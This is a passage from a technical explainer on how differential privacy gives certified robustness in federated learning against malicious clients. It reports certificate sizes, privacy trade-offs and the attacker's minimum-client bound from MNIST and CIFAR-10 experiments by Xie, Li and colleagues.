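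The main MNIST experiment had 200 clients and the easy task of telling zeros from ones, with $\delta = 0.0029$. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, a confidence of 0.99 in one class and 0.01 in the other gives $K \approx 3.4$, which covers three malicious clients. Even perfect confidence raises $K$ only to 4.5. Xie, Li and colleagues report that the certificate covers about four at this setting, with a clean accuracy of 97%. Elsewhere they give about five at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4. These reported counts are 2% to 2.5% of the clients.

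More privacy doesn't always strengthen the certificate, because a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the fraction in front larger but requires more noise, which reduces the model's confidence. For telling airplanes from birds on CIFAR-10, the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15. When clients' data differed more, the certificate covered fewer attackers because the models were less confident.

Estimating the average confidence means repeating the whole training, 1,000 times in the main experiments. Each run uses the clients' data again, so the privacy losses add up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 630, which is no meaningful protection. A 70-run version on CIFAR-10 covered four attackers with a total $\varepsilon$ of 10.15, but with a confidence level of only 80%. The server therefore has to trade privacy against the strength of the certificate.

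### The attacker's minimum cost

Xie, Li and colleagues also calculated how many clients an attacker needs for a given amount of success. They measure the attacker's failure by an expected loss $J$, for example the model's error on backdoor inputs when the attacker's label counts as correct. To cut $J$ to $1/\tau$ of its value without an attack, the attacker needs, if $\delta$ is negligible, at least

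$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \tau}{\varepsilon}$$

clients. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, halving the loss takes at least two clients and cutting it to a tenth takes at least four. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the minimums are 7 and 24. Unlike the certificate for predictions, this one always gets stronger with more privacy, though the model's accuracy still suffers.

The tests included backdoors with a trigger, backdoors that several clients plant in pieces, and false labels. With few attackers, the actual loss was close to the calculated minimum, but with many attackers a gap remained, so either stronger attacks exist or the calculation is too pessimistic. Multiplying malicious updates by 50 or 100 hardly helped the attacker, because the server clips long updates. On CIFAR-10, the noisy models kept high accuracy with up to 10 malicious clients and did about as well as, or better than, Krum, the median and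 four other robust rules.

For organizations such as hospitals, Xie, Li and colleagues also considered privacy for single training examples. In this setting, attackers follow the protocol and can only poison data. In an MNIST experiment with ten clients, the certificate covered about 12 poisoned examples at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4. One dishonest hospital employee might poison fewer examples than that, but someone who compromised the hospital's database would probably poison more.

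Recent work on certificates includes *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which uses measures of the distance between probability distributions, as the proof of CRFL does. Recent work on attacks against private training includes *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), which concerns backdoors in differentially private federated learning. If an attack changes an answer in such a system, the theorem still holds, but either the attacker has more clients than the certificate covers for that input or $\varepsilon$ is too large for it to cover any clients.
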